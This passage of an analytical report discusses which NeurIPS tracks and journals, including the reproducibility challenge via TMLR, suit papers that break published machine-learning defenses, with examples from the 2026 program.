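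The NeurIPS Evaluations & Datasets Track looks like the best match for papers that break published defenses. Its call for papers explicitly invites audits and stress tests of earlier evaluations and does not require a new model or better performance. Tramèr and colleagues described their attacks as tests of whether each defense's original evaluation was adequate, which fits the call almost exactly. Accepted papers appear in the NeurIPS proceedings.

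The paper might have needed reorganizing, because the track's reviewing guidelines call for systematic analysis of evaluations. Arranging it by type of mistake, such as an inconsistent loss function or too few attack steps, would fit those guidelines better than presenting thirteen separate accounts of attacks with most of the detail in an appendix.

Reviewers in this NeurIPS track may not use any language models or AI agents, so a reviewer who wanted to rerun thirteen attacks would have to do it without an agent. NeurIPS has good reasons to protect the confidentiality of submissions, but the rule makes attacks harder to check just as agents are becoming good at such work.

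A paper that breaks one defense with a known attack would be harder to get accepted by any of these routes. Under Negative Results, it would suffer because few people would find the result surprising. Under General, reviewers could ask who would build on it. The Evaluations & Datasets Track might accept it if the critic showed that the same testing mistake was likely to affect other defenses, but that would take more work than the break itself.

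### The reproducibility route and TMLR

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) began at ICLR in 2018 as an experiment in which volunteers tried to reproduce published results. It became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. The organizers say in NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) that the field's "standard metric of novelty" does not easily reward reproducibility studies, and that they value a careful failure to reproduce a result as much as a confirmation.

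The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) requires a paper to be accepted first by *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that reviews papers continuously and in public. The MLRC committee then briefly checks that the paper fits the track. When TMLR launched in 2022, it asked reviewers mainly whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would want to know the findings. It does not require a new method or a judgment that the result is important.

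Those criteria suit a defense break better than any of the NeurIPS categories. All three reviewers of the 2020 study accepted that its results were correct, and many TMLR readers would have wanted to know them. Even a one-line correction to a defense's test code could meet both criteria if people were using the defense. Reviewers can still resist, however. Schaeffer and colleagues report that one researcher who sent a critique to TMLR had to argue forcefully against indifferent reviewers before the journal accepted it.

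The rules for taking a paper from TMLR to NeurIPS are stricter. According to NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026), the paper's central focus must be reproducibility, and the work it studies must have appeared at a top machine-learning conference or journal since 2025. Qi and colleagues' repeated runs of the attacks on TAR would fit easily, since ICLR published TAR in 2025, but the attack on Sabre would not, because Sabre appeared at a security conference in 2024. Papers in the track remain TMLR papers and do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings.

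A strict reproduction repeats the designers' flawed attack, so a student who only runs the released code will usually miss the problem. The result may even strengthen confidence in a weak defense. The organizers encourage authors to test claims in new settings and look for their limits, which allows them to try an adaptive attack.

### What NeurIPS accepted in 2026

One of the 16 papers on the MLRC (2026) list is the critique that Schaeffer and colleagues had released as an example of what their proposed track might publish. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch examined min-p, a method for choosing each next word from the probabilities a language model produces. ICLR had selected the min-p paper, its 18th highest-scoring submission, for an oral presentation in 2025. According to Schaeffer's blog post, the critique grew out of a student's failed attempt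 to improve on min-p. After three months, the student felt that all such methods were about equally good and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

The critique, which the proposal uses as an example, won one of two Outstanding Paper Awards in the reproducibility track. This weakens the case for a new track, since the critique reached a major conference without one. But NeurIPS scheduled the critique's presentation for December 2026, more than a year and a half after ICLR 2025, and the call for papers does not provide for a link from the original paper to the critique.

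Judging by the titles, only one of the 16 papers concerns a defense against misuse. It is a systematic reproducibility study by Zerkowski, Chaudhuri and colleagues of FaceLock, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay*. FaceLock slightly alters a portrait, much as Glaze alters an artwork, so that AI editing tools distort the person's face beyond recognition. The reproducibility study is the closest paper in the track to a defense break, though a re-test can also confirm that a defense works.

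Defense breaks appear to be rare elsewhere on the program. None of the 88 papers in NeurIPS's journal track mentions a break in its title, although two titles describe new detectors, one for malicious prompts and one for poisoned training data. None of the six papers that won NeurIPS main-track awards breaks a defense.

The main track is too large for these lists to show much about it. *NeurIPS 2026* (Sokolov and Kogan, 2026) puts it at 7,896 papers, and no count by contribution type appears to be public. A count of the Negative Results papers would probably miss most breaks anyway, because authors who read the guidelines closely have good reason to choose the General type.
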